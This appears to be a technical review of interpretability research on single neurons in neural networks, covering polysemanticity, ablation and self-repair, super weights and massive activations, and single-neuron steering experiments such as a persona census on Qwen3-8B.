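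Superposition predicts that neurons in smaller networks will mix more unrelated things, whereas recursive generalization predicts that they will respond to broader but still coherent categories. Cammarata trained image networks across a 300-fold range of sizes and reports broader, coherent categories in the smaller ones. In small networks, a single neuron responded to many kinds of car, while in large networks several neurons each responded to some of those kinds. InceptionV1, an older image model that supplied much of the early evidence for polysemanticity, had almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. After improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

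Cammarata also revisits the circuit that introduced the idea of superposition in 2020, in which a car feature seemed to spread over several dog neurons. He and Chris Olah had interpreted this as a way of storing the car feature for later layers to recover, but he now reports that nothing in the later layers recovers it.

The weak point of recursive generalization is that people can find a link between almost any two things, and the more steps they are allowed, the easier it gets. A fair test would mix pairs of triggers from the same neuron with pairs from different neurons and have judges rate how related each pair is without knowing which kind it is. Watching a neuron develop during training, as Cammarata has done for some, is better evidence than explaining its triggers afterward.

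Even perfectly clean neurons wouldn't rule out superposition elsewhere in a transformer. The 442,368 neurons of Qwen3-8B write to a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, or 108 neurons per dimension, so their write directions can't all be perpendicular. Cammarata's case concerns what the neurons respond to, not how the stream keeps their contributions apart.

Cammarata works at Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools and benefits if people believe that networks can be understood. Its stake in this dispute is less clear, because Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, a podcast with Goodfire's founder, Eric Ho, promotes the company's success at disentangling superposition, a problem that Cammarata now thinks researchers misdiagnosed.

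### Measuring what a neuron does

In Goodfire's technical paper, Tigges and colleagues are more cautious and accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. They judge a neuron by how the rest of the network uses it, tracing which earlier neurons make it fire and which later ones use its output. They then group firings that work in similar ways into *modes*. Most neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B have either a single mode or one that accounts for nearly all of their effect. For example, one neuron has a main mode for Colorado and a rare second mode for tornadoes.

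They then had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions of them. Given a description, a judge model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. The agents could also write passages that activated a neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. Because these passages were new, they are good evidence that the descriptions capture something real about what activates the neurons.

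Another test measures how well a description captures a neuron's effect on the network's output. Tigges and colleagues removed a neuron, substituted activations that a model had guessed from the description, and measured how much of the damage this repaired. For strong activations, the substitutes repaired 73 percent of the damage that could be repaired, which may be less than the total damage. If removing a neuron raised the loss by 0.010, for example, and the best possible substitute could undo 0.008 of that, a 73 percent recovery would undo about 0.0058, or 58 percent of the total. This is still a much harder test than the 2023 correlation score, because it counts only activity that affects the network's predictions.

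Shone and Dunlap start with a neuron's effect on the model's output rather than with what activates it. Neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires when the model recalls the password-cracking program John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. These triggers look unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the token "John" more likely. An automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention John.

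Shone and Dunlap translate write directions into words with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a computation changes when each input changes slightly. The J-lens averages these tables over many positions in many texts, which gives one fixed translation from each layer to the model's vocabulary. Using it, they found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of sampled cases. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model.

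The translation has flaws. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions contribute very noisy values that corrupt the average, and they propose a version of the lens that filters them out. Because the lens translates into tokens, it may also miss concepts that no single word expresses.

The 1 percent figure is about what neurons add, while the older finding that many neurons fire for unrelated inputs is about what activates them, so the two are compatible. A neuron that supplies "John" for both a hacking tool and an apostle counts as adding one concept. This is the right way to count for predicting the effect of a push on the neuron, because the push adds the same vector whatever the text is about. But someone using the neuron to detect discussions of the Bible would still have a problem, because it also fires for the hacking tool.

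### Thresholds, test texts and controls

How many things a neuron responds to depends on how weak an activation still counts. Cammarata gives the example of a neuron for the *Titanic* that also activates more weakly for other voyages and steam engines, so with a looser threshold it covers ships and technology of the period. He acknowledges this dependence, calls the audits preliminary, and says the overall percentage is only a rough guide. In small samples he examined more closely, about 97 percent of strong activations were free of arbitrary mixtures. inneratom-ai has announced a labeling study to test the 90 percent estimate but has not yet reported results.

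Ignoring weak activations is reasonable if they have little effect. Tigges and colleagues find that neurons exert most of their influence when their activation is in the top or bottom 3 percent of its range of percentiles, and deleting the weakest activations did little damage in their model. (How many neurons a model needs on each token is a matter for the next section.)

The 95 percent accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because random text is easy to rule out. A judge can separate passages about Colorado from random text even if the neuron responds to all of the Rocky Mountain states. Passages about Utah and Wyoming would expose the error, just as "2001" would have in Huang and colleagues' example. High accuracy can also mislead when a neuron rarely fires strongly. Suppose it does so in 100 out of 100,000 passages, and the judge is right 95 percent of the time on both those passages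 and the rest. The judge will correctly flag 95 passages and wrongly flag 4,995, so fewer than 2 percent of the passages it flags will be correct.

Shone and Dunlap cite earlier work in which the explanation of a neuron changed with the dataset. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that interpretability is most valuable where models behave unexpectedly, so researchers should test descriptions on unusual inputs such as gibberish, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) and made-up patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. Goodfire's agents wrote passages that go beyond the original text, but they wrote them to fit the descriptions. Those passages therefore can't reveal a trigger that a description leaves out, such as an unexpected one in a jailbreak.

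In a mixture-of-experts model, some of the neurons' apparent selectivity can come from how the model sorts its tokens. inneratom-ai found that neurons in two such models look unusually selective only when measured on the tokens the model sends to their group. When they sorted the same tokens with an ordinary clustering algorithm, the neurons looked almost as selective. They haven't checked the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the sorting depends much less on which token it is. The objection doesn't apply to Cammarata's 90 percent figure, because Qwen3-32B isn't a mixture of experts.

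More generally, interpretability methods can find patterns where none exist. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) notes that several methods, including SAEs and even some causal analyses, can produce plausible explanations of networks whose weights are still random. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found "brain activity" related to the people's emotions because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance.

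Tigges and colleagues compare neurons with random directions, which helps show whether neurons are special within a trained model. Running the same agents on an untrained copy would instead show how often they report a clear function for a neuron that has never learned one. The repair test is less prone to such false reports than judging whether a description sounds right, because it requires the guessed activations to improve the model's predictions. SAEs need the same controls, so the dead-salmon problem is no reason to prefer them to neurons.

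The most direct evidence against using neurons to explain a network comes from AlexNet, an image model. In *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025) compared AlexNet's most important neurons with its most important *principal components*, the perpendicular directions along which activations vary most. The principal components explained the network more completely, and people in a user study found them easier to interpret.

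Part of that advantage is mathematically guaranteed, because no set of neurons can capture more variance than the same number of leading principal components. If two neurons vary equally and have a correlation of 0.8, for example, the first principal component captures 90 percent of their total variance, while either neuron's own axis captures 50 percent. But this doesn't guarantee that people will find the components easier to understand, so the user study is the more informative result. AlexNet is also an old design, and Cammarata's experiments with InceptionV1 suggest that architecture has a large effect on how interpretable neurons are. The finding is a counterexample to the idea that neurons are always the best units, but weak evidence about language models from 2026.

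A neuron with a clear function may still matter very little to any one behavior. Recall of a fact usually depends on many neurons, with no single one decisive. Yet when Shone and Dunlap traced it, the neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact, so the process could be interpreted neuron by neuron.

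## Removing units from artificial networks

An experimenter can delete any unit of an artificial network exactly, undo the deletion and move on to the next. The effect depends heavily on which units are deleted. When Qin and colleagues deleted ten random MLP neurons from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, perplexity rose from 17.920 to an average of 17.922 over 100 draws. Deleting the ten neurons that their search had ranked as most important raised it to 73.6. Deleting a thousand at random gave an average perplexity of 113 with a standard deviation of 191, probably because some draws included an important neuron.

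Researchers working on image classifiers had already asked whether one can recognize the important units by what they respond to.

### Selective units in image classifiers

It seems natural that a unit that responds to only one kind of input should matter a lot. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, tested this on three image classifiers. Their units were single neurons in the simplest network and whole *feature maps* in the other two. (A feature map applies the same pattern detector at every position in the picture.) They scored each unit's selectivity as

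$$\frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}},$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is its average activity for its favorite class and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ its average activity for all the others. A unit that fires for a single class scores 1, and a unit that is equally active for every class scores 0.

They then set each unit to zero and measured how much worse the network became. In the network for handwritten digits, a unit's selectivity was almost unrelated to the damage from removing it (rank correlation 0.095). In a network trained on small photographs, removing the more selective feature maps did less damage (−0.428), mainly because of the early layers. Setting feature maps to their average activity did more damage than setting them to zero. That may be because many of them are inactive on most pictures, so zero is a more typical value for them than the average.

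Morcos and colleagues also found that networks differ in how much they rely on single units. Networks trained on randomly shuffled labels, which they can only memorize, failed after far fewer units were removed than networks trained on correct labels. Dropout protected the memorizing networks only up to the share of units it had switched off during training. This fits the argument in the theory section that dropout encourages only enough redundancy to withstand the removals made during training.

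Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that most of the damage doesn't show up in overall accuracy. Their version of AlexNet sorted photographs into 365 kinds of place, and one of its units responded to beds. Removing that unit lowered overall accuracy from 50.6 to 50.4 percent, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. A loss of 23 points in one class out of 365 lowers the overall figure by 0.06 points. Removing a unit for waterfalls lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points. Across all units, removing the more selective ones reduced overall accuracy less but reduced accuracy on the worst-affected class more.

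Looking only at the worst-hit class exaggerates the effect somewhat, because with 365 classes and 200 test pictures of each, accuracy on some class will drop by chance. But the classes that lost accuracy were usually the ones the unit's preferences would suggest. For example, removing the waterfall unit also lowered accuracy on fountains and hot springs. Classes rarely depended on one unit alone. When Zhou and colleagues removed the five units that mattered most to a class, accuracy on it fell by about 28 points on average, and with ten it fell by more than 40. Removing random units instead made almost no difference.

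*Selectivity Considered Harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) tests whether a network has to learn selective units at all. Leavitt and Morcos added the average selectivity score to the training loss so that they could raise or lower selectivity. Lowering it improved one network's accuracy by more than 2 points. In another, they cut selectivity by a factor of 2.5 with no loss of accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a loss of about 2 points. Raising selectivity reduced accuracy in every network. The selectivity removed from single units didn't seem to have simply moved to directions spread over several units.

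These findings are compatible. AlexNet needs its bed unit to recognize bedrooms because training happened to put the information there, and a network trained differently could do the same job without such a unit. Both Morcos papers measured selectivity for whole classes, such as ambulances, rather than for features that several classes share, such as wheels, so they don't rule out that networks need units that respond to shared features.

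### Self-repair

Leavitt and Morcos point out that deleting one unit at a time can make an important unit look useless, because other units may carry the same information. The three-neuron model in the first section has such backups, but their output doesn't change when a neuron is lost. In a language model, later parts can change their output when an earlier part is removed, which researchers call *self-repair*.

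*The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes this for attention layers. When the researchers ablated one layer while the model was recalling a fact, another layer made up for part of the loss, even in models trained without dropout. They also found that late MLP layers lower the score of the leading token, which alone could produce some self-repair. Suppose the late layers subtract half of that score. If attention gives the token a score of 4, it ends up with 2. If an attention layer that contributed 2 of those 4 points is removed, the late layers subtract only 1 from the remaining 2, so the token's final score falls by 1 rather than 2.

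Self-repair is the difference between a component's *direct effect* and the drop in the correct token's score when the component is ablated. The direct effect is what the component adds straight to that score, excluding anything later layers do in response. If an attention head has a direct effect of 2 and ablating it lowers the score by 0.5, the rest of the model has repaired 1.5. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures this for each head of Pythia-1B over a million tokens, replacing the head's output with its output on other text, and focuses on the 2 percent of tokens where the head has the largest direct effect. For many heads in the later layers, the rest of the model repairs part of the loss but not all of it.

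Rescaling can also cause repair even when no part of the model has learned to compensate. Removing a component often reduces the norm of the residual stream, so the final rescaling enlarges everything that remains, including other contributions to the correct token.

Both studies show that a small effect from removing one unit is weak evidence that the unit contributes little. Removing units in groups, or removing everything except a chosen group, is a safer test. Both studies removed attention components, which are much larger than neurons, so they don't establish how much self-repair follows the loss of a single neuron.

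### How many neurons are enough

If an experimenter removes everything outside a group and the behavior survives, the backups can't be responsible, because they are gone too. This is how Arora and colleagues arrived at their roughly 200 neurons for subject–verb agreement. They ranked neurons by their estimated influence on the model's preference for the correct verb, kept the highest-ranked ones and averaged the rest. Their measure of success is called *faithfulness*:

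$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{group kept}) - m(\text{all averaged})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{all averaged})},$$

where $m$ is the score of the correct verb minus the score of the incorrect one. If the full model prefers "are" by 4 points, the model with every neuron averaged has no preference, and the group alone prefers "are" by 3.9, faithfulness is 0.975.

A second measure, *completeness*, uses the same formula for the opposite experiment, which removes the group and keeps everything else. It should be near zero. If other neurons could produce the preference without the group, the preference would survive and completeness would be high. The group of about 200 neurons scored close to perfect on both measures. As a group, they are nearly sufficient for the preference and also necessary for it, but the test doesn't measure how much any single neuron matters.

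The number is small partly because the task is narrow. The averages came from sentences built on the same templates, so the averaged neurons still supplied what those sentences have in common, such as the fact that a verb comes next. The 200 neurons had to supply only the difference between singular and plural. Arora and colleagues also counted a neuron separately at each token position, so the number of distinct neurons may be lower.

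Predicting ordinary text takes far more neurons. When Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2 percent of activations, they kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons (7.8 percent) in the chosen experts at each layer, not counting the always-active expert. When inneratom-ai counted that expert too, the share of active neurons kept was about 18 percent. The share fell to 12 percent when all the active neurons were ranked together, instead of exempting the always-active expert's neurons from removal. That is still a small minority, but the result depends a good deal on which neurons are counted and how they are ranked.

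In the check on 23 models, which allowed the same 2.9 percent rise in loss, the pattern already described for Gemma 3 also held in the other three families of ordinary, non-expert models. The share of neurons needed fell with size, but the number rose, because the total number of neurons grew faster than the share fell (36-fold in Gemma 3):

| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
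|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Whether larger models are "sparser" depends on whether one measures the share or the number of neurons behind a prediction. The number matters more to someone who wants to explain the prediction by reading those neurons, since reading 286,000 of them would take a lot of work.

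Two features of the test probably inflate these numbers. First, it ranks neurons by activation alone, but a neuron with a smaller activation can add more to the stream if its write direction is long enough, so a better ranking might keep fewer neurons. Second, the test allows the loss to rise by 2.9 percent, which is a smaller absolute rise for a better model (0.058 if the loss is 2, compared with 0.087 if the loss is 3). Larger models may therefore need more neurons partly because their loss is allowed to rise less.

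### Massive activations and super weights

A few *critical units* are so important that a model can no longer write a sentence without them. They are closely linked to *massive activations*, values in the residual stream that can be thousands of times larger than the rest. Massive activations appear at the same few coordinates whatever the text is about, and often at its first token. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports that they occur only in the intermediate layers. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) adds that they emerge abruptly in one layer and then keep nearly the same direction.

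When researchers set just four of the millions of activations in Llama 2 7B to zero, all four of them massive activations, the model's performance collapsed. Setting the same four to their average values did almost no harm. The model evidently depends on these values being present, but not on their varying with the text. Similarly, region A's constant input in the songbird example carried no information about the song, but suddenly removing it stopped the song.

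Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, traced these spikes to single weights. Deleting one such *super weight* raised perplexity about a thousandfold, reduced accuracy on standard tests to the level of guessing, and made the model put almost all its probability on very common words such as "the". The super weights they found are in early layers, in the matrix that turns the neurons' activations into the MLP block's output, so each is one entry in one neuron's write direction. If the entry is 0.8 and the neuron's activation is 1,000, it adds 800 to a coordinate whose usual size might be about 1. Later layers add to the stream without overwriting it, so the spike persists.

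Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) repeated the deletions on ten models in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, a paper mainly about why training only the super weights fails.

| Model | How they chose the weights | Weights deleted | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | published positions | 2 | 13.09 | 47,951 |
| OLMo-7B | published positions | 2 | 9.59 | 42,024 |
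| Phi-3-mini | published positions | 6 | 9.48 | 3,543 |
| Mistral-7B | published positions | 1 | 8.08 | infinite |
| Llama-3-8B | published positions | 3 | 7.44 | infinite |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | largest weights | 2 | 8.92 | 8.92 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | largest weights | 2 | 9.51 | 9.51 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | largest weights | 2 | 11.96 | 11.96 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | largest weights | 2 | 12.21 | 12.21 |
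| Gemma-2-9B-it | largest weights | 2 | 24.08 | 24.04 |

Subramanian and colleagues conclude that the effect is not universal, but the table can't support that, because its two halves used different methods. For the models that collapsed, they deleted weights at positions that Yu and colleagues had found by looking for the spike in activation. For the others, they deleted the largest weights. A weight's effect is its size times the activation of its neuron, so a weight of 1.2 on a nearly inactive neuron has almost no effect. The largest weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B are larger than those in OLMo-1B (1.20 against 0.83). The second half of the table shows that deleting a very large weight can be harmless, but not whether these five models have super weights somewhere else.

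Qin and colleagues found small sets of critical units in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and in the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B. This is some evidence that these models depend on single weights, but it doesn't prove it, because the units are larger than single weights. For Llama-3.1-8B, an obvious next step would be to delete the weights at the three positions known from Llama-3-8B. Those positions may well have carried over, since Qin and colleagues found that the critical units of one 70-billion-weight Llama model were also critical in two earlier versions.

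How bad a collapse looks also depends on the test. OLMo-7B's perplexity rose more than 4,000-fold, but its accuracy on four-option science questions fell only from 73.3 to 60.5 percent. The science test compares the probabilities of four fixed answers, so a model can still do quite well after losing the ability to write.

### Three "neurons" in a 72-billion-weight model

Qin and colleagues report that removing three neurons out of 1.1 billion destroys Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. But the model has 80 layers with 29,568 MLP neurons in each, about 2.4 million in total. Even counting every output of every weight matrix in those layers gives only about 7 million. The paper doesn't explain the 1.1 billion figure, so the ratio of three to a billion means little.

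Most of the critical units in this model are outputs of the same matrix that contains the super weights. Each output is one coordinate of the vector that an MLP block adds to the residual stream. It combines the contributions of all 29,568 neurons in the layer, so it is a direction rather than a neuron. Zeroing it also cancels any super weight that feeds it.

Removing actual neurons did much less damage than zeroing output coordinates. Qin and colleagues also deleted gated neurons by zeroing the outputs of the two matrices that feed them. This works because each neuron's value is a product, with one factor from each matrix. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, deleting the thousand highest-ranked neurons raised perplexity to 307, while zeroing four output coordinates raised it to 1.6 million.

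All 21 models tested had critical sets, but the sets and their effects varied widely. The search stopped as soon as removing units had raised perplexity tenfold on a short passage. In Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct this took 45 units, and perplexity on Wikipedia text rose only from 7.4 to 101. In Gemma-7B, removing three units raised perplexity on Wikipedia text to 6 × 10²¹. A model that guessed evenly among Gemma's roughly 256,000 tokens would have a perplexity of about 256,000, so the damaged Gemma does far worse than guessing because it assigns high probability to the wrong tokens.

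For two of the smaller models, they removed every possible combination of the four critical units. The table gives the worst result for each number of units:

| Units removed | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| none | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| any one | 18.5 | 13.7 |
| any two | 19.7 | 14.2 |
| any three | 24.9 | 30.2 |
| all four | 1,585,571 | 386,563 |

Any one of the four units is enough to keep the model working, so none is necessary by itself. An experimenter who tested them one at a time would have seen nothing unusual about any of them.

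### How a constant value can be indispensable

Qin and colleagues interpret the sudden collapse as the failure of a tightly connected circuit. The rescaling effect described in the theory section offers a simpler explanation. Suppose a stream has 2,048 coordinates, four of size 1,000 and the rest of size 1. Rescaling divides everything by about 44, so the ordinary coordinates reach the next block at about 0.02. If three of the large coordinates are removed, the divisor falls to about 22 and the ordinary ones only double, because one large coordinate is enough to keep them small. If the fourth is removed too, the divisor falls to 1 and the ordinary coordinates become another 22 times larger.

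Qin and colleagues looked for changes in the normalization and found none in any layer. They also removed the normalization from one layer at a time, and the model still collapsed. Neither check is decisive. Normalization produces outputs of a standard size regardless of the input, so they may have found a change of exactly zero only because they measured the output. Removing normalization from one layer also leaves it in place in all the others.

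In another experiment, which fits the rescaling explanation fairly well, they multiplied the seven critical units of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct by various factors. Zeroing the units raised perplexity from 5.5 to 3.9 million, but reversing their signs raised it only to 25.8, and halving them only to 6.1. A reversed spike is as large as the original, so it still keeps the other coordinates small. But multiplying the units by 0.3 raised perplexity to 2,194, which the rescaling arithmetic doesn't predict, since a spike of 300 would still be much larger than the other coordinates.

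Perhaps some later step requires the value to exceed a threshold. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) describes such a threshold, in which one MLP block produces massive activations only when a particular channel's value is extreme enough. It also reports that an earlier explanation of massive activations holds for only a few models, so the details probably differ between models.

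A massive activation on the first token can affect all later tokens through attention. An attention head divides its attention among the tokens so far, and the shares must add up to 1 even if none of the tokens is relevant. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* finds that normalization turns a token with massive activations into nearly the same vector in every text. Heads can then direct their spare attention to that token, which makes it an *attention sink*.

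Suppose a head gives the sink a score of 8 and each of 100 other tokens a score of 2. Each token's share of attention is proportional to the exponential of its score, so the sink gets 80 percent and the other tokens share the remaining 20 percent. If the spike disappears and the sink's score falls to 2, the other tokens get 99 percent. The head then adds about five times as much irrelevant material to the stream, and many other heads do the same at every token.

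Researchers still disagree about how the spikes and the sinks are related. *Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* questions the common view that the spikes are the main cause of the sinks, and argues that the two jointly stop tokens from mixing too much. The conference abstract of the *Spike* paper, *Anatomy of Massive Activations and Attention Sinks*, calls their co-occurrence largely an artifact of transformer design, because they stop occurring together when the network normalizes its activations at a different point. If so, some of this fragility may come from design choices rather than being inevitable in language models. In the talk abstract *On the Functional Role of Outliers in Large Language Models*, Qiu of Alibaba's Qwen team treats both spikes and sinks as ways of rescaling everything else.

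The clearest case of a network depending on one coordinate is LLaDA-8B, a *diffusion* language model, which starts from masked text and fills in the gaps over several rounds. In *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models*, Conzelmann, Catalan-Tatjer and Liu (2026) found that channel 3848 of its stream stays extremely large on every token through the first half of the layers. When they removed the channel, accuracy on a small set of school math problems fell from 83 percent to zero, and the model answered a question about the cost of 16 glasses by repeating "buy". Conzelmann and colleagues compare the channel to a constant that the network has learned to add.

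Removing the largest channel of Llama-3.1-8B lowered its score by only 4 points. Llama may still have critical channels, because testing one channel would miss a group that the model can't do without but whose members can stand in for one another. Conzelmann and colleagues also trained two small models that differed only in their training objective, and they attribute the pattern to diffusion training.

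LLaDA is sturdier than Llama in other respects. With each weight stored in only 3 bits, which introduces small errors almost everywhere, LLaDA lost 1.8 points on the math problems and Llama lost 64.7. A network can tolerate errors spread over billions of weights and still fail when it loses one coordinate. Mixture-of-experts models have larger weak points. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* identifies a very small number of experts that play a pivotal role.

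Critical units have nearly the same values whatever the text, so they don't correspond to traits such as politeness, which vary between replies. They can, however, keep other values in the range that later layers need to produce any reply.

The damage is therefore general. Qin and colleagues tested three models with 70 billion or more weights on seven benchmarks covering knowledge, reasoning, coding and following instructions, and every score was exactly zero after they removed the critical units. Random guessing would get about a tenth of the answers right on one benchmark with up to ten options per question, so a score of zero there means the model no longer produced anything the graders could read as an answer. Two of the models answered every sample question with a string of slashes, so the tests can't show whether they still had the knowledge to answer.

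## Steering a language model through one neuron

Removing one ordinary neuron from a language model rarely changes what the model writes, but pushing one hard enough sometimes changes it completely. In October 2026, Joshua Fonseca Rivera measured how often this happens across a whole model, Qwen3-8B, in the *Neuron Persona Library* from the first section. The model claimed to be something other than an AI in 34,220 of 884,736 replies, or 3.9 percent. Between 3.9 and 7.7 percent of its neurons can produce such a reply on their own, depending on how often the upward and downward pushes on the same neuron both produced one.

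### How hard the census pushed

Each push adds a multiple $c$ of the neuron's write direction $w$ to the residual stream after the neuron's layer, where

$$c = \pm\,\alpha\,\frac{r}{\lVert w\rVert}.$$

Here $r$ is the median length of the stream at that layer and $\alpha$ is the strength. Dividing by the length of $w$ makes the added vector equally long for every neuron in a layer. If $r$ is 200 and $w$ has length 2, a strength of 1.25 gives a multiple of 125 and an added vector of length 250. The formula doesn't include the neuron's activation, so the multiple can fall outside the range that the neuron reaches on real text.

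Fonseca Rivera retried incoherent replies at lower strengths, which brought the census to 1,891,603 replies. Each push got at most three retries, so at least 38 percent of the pushes must have produced incoherent text at the starting strength of 1.25. Keeping the coherent reply from the strongest push shows roughly how much a neuron can change a reply that still makes sense, but it doesn't identify the weakest push that would have had the same effect.

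Besides the personas, the library lists 35,074 off-topic replies and 8,827 in which the model was still an assistant but acted distinctly strange. Together these make up about 9 percent of the total. The rest include normal replies, milder changes and text that only repeats itself, so even a vector about as long as the whole stream usually does not give Qwen a new identity.

Another model, Claude Haiku 5.5, sorted the replies, and no person has checked its labels. If it mistook 1 percent of the other 850,516 replies for personas, about 8,500 of the 34,220 personas would be false. The replies can also change between runs. Qwen always chose its most likely next token, but processing the prompts in different batches can change how the arithmetic is rounded. Under strong pushes, a change of batch alone altered about a third of the replies. Clear personas were more stable, and 536 of 580 reappeared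 when Fonseca Rivera reran them.

All of these counts come from a single question, "Who are you?", which favors personas. A reply usually starts with "I am", followed by a noun. A neuron that normally helps the model write about diseases might make that noun "smallpox virus" without having anything to do with the model's identity. On a question about cooking, steering the same neuron might just bring disease into the answer.

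What counts as a changed identity also depends on the model. Breen (*Talkie Persona Library*) tried the method on 400 randomly chosen neurons of Talkie, a model trained only on text from before 1931, and then searched further in promising layers. Even without a push, Talkie normally answers the identity question as a historical person or with a profession, so Breen warns that the number of personas alone doesn't measure the effect of the pushes.

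### What random vectors of the same size do

Pushes this large might change some replies regardless of their direction. The obvious control is to add random vectors of the same length. The library's description of its method doesn't mention this control, though it would take little compute. If 3.9 percent of random vectors also produced personas, testing 1,000 of them would measure that share with a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points.

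*Many Are My Names* (2026) reports a similar control for SAE features, using 50 random directions at each of three layers. At these layers, 72, 60 and 40 percent of the random directions had a stable, visible effect on the model's replies. Of the random directions that had an effect, 69 to 85 percent had an indistinct one, meaning that it was consistent in only a few groups of test replies, compared with 21 to 26 percent of the SAE features. Some random directions brought up a particular concept, such as "burdens", or a melancholic tone, but none induced the model's assistant character.

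Random vectors do much worse when the goal is one specific change. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) describes a vector that makes Gemma-2-9B-IT use more analogies. The vector raised a combined quality score from about 3.22 to 3.94, while random vectors of the same length left it unchanged.

A large random push will often change something about a reply but is unlikely to cause a change that the experimenter picked in advance. The persona count includes almost any change of identity (a monk or a teapot would count as much as a smallpox virus), so a random control might also produce a fair number of personas. The size of the push is a much less convincing explanation when a neuron switches every reply to Chinese.

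That reasoning assumes a push of fixed strength. In *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026), random directions and single coordinates of the activations, which the paper calls neurons, rarely steered a model at a fixed strength, but both could steer effectively when the strength varied with the context. The information about what to do can then come from when and how hard the method pushes, so success is weak evidence that the direction itself is special.

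### When the behavior changes before the text collapses

In June 2026, Hongliang Liu of the security company Palo Alto Networks proposed a way to determine when one neuron can control a behavior. *Leverage Is Not Reach* starts from the observation that a transformer rescales the stream before each block, so later blocks respond to the stream's direction and not its length. The effect of a push therefore depends on how far it turns the stream toward the neuron's write direction.

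Suppose the stream is a vector $r$ and the experimenter adds $t$ times the write direction $w$. The two are usually almost perpendicular, so they form the short sides of a right triangle whose hypotenuse is the new stream. Liu measures alignment by the cosine of the angle between the new stream and $w$, which is the side along $w$ divided by the hypotenuse. If $g = t\lVert w\rVert/\lVert r\rVert$ is the size of the push relative to the stream, then

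$$\text{alignment} = \frac{t\lVert w\rVert}{\sqrt{\lVert r\rVert^2 + t^2\lVert w\rVert^2}} = \frac{g}{\sqrt{1+g^2}}.$$

After rescaling, the original contents of the stream shrink to $1/\sqrt{1+g^2}$ of their former size.

| Size of push ($g$) | Alignment | Original contents | Where this size comes up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 0.296 | 96% | text from Gemma 3 collapses |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 89% | weakest push in the persona census |
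| 1.0 | 0.71 | 71% | push and stream equally long |
| 1.25 | 0.78 | 62% | strongest push in the persona census |
| 1.5 | 0.83 | 55% | text from Qwen and Llama models collapses, roughly |

Alignments measured in six models matched the formula to two decimal places, which confirms the geometry. Predicting behavior also requires the *trigger*, the alignment at which the behavior changes, and the *ceiling*, the alignment at which the text breaks down into repetition or nonsense. A neuron can control the behavior only if its trigger is below its ceiling. Liu calls the range between them the *control window*.

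The clearest example is neuron 13312 in layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, which Liu pushed while the model completed sums such as "3 + 4 =". The model kept adding up to an alignment of about 0.3, then multiplied beyond that, answering 12 instead of 7. Its output began to break down at an alignment of about 0.75, not far below a ceiling of about 0.84. A damaged model could give many different wrong answers, so the switch to the correct product is good evidence that the push changed the operation and didn't just impair the model's arithmetic.

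Language switching, as in the Qwen3-4B neuron that turns English replies into Chinese, also has a trigger of about 0.3. The trigger is higher for refusal (covered in a later section), at about 0.45, and for a Qwen3.5-2B neuron that makes the model call every simple sum "mathematically impossible", at about 0.6.

To measure ceilings, Liu pushed 24 random neurons in each model until the text became repetitive. Five Qwen and Llama models collapsed, on average, when the push was 1.37 to 1.65 times as long as the stream. Collapse at 1.5 means a ceiling of 0.83, which leaves plenty of room for a behavior that flips at 0.3. Gemma-3-4B collapsed at 0.31. Its ceiling is therefore 0.296, just under the same trigger, so its text should collapse slightly before the behavior flips. (The gap is so small that a slight error in either number would reverse the verdict. For refusal, with its higher trigger,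 the conclusion is much safer.)

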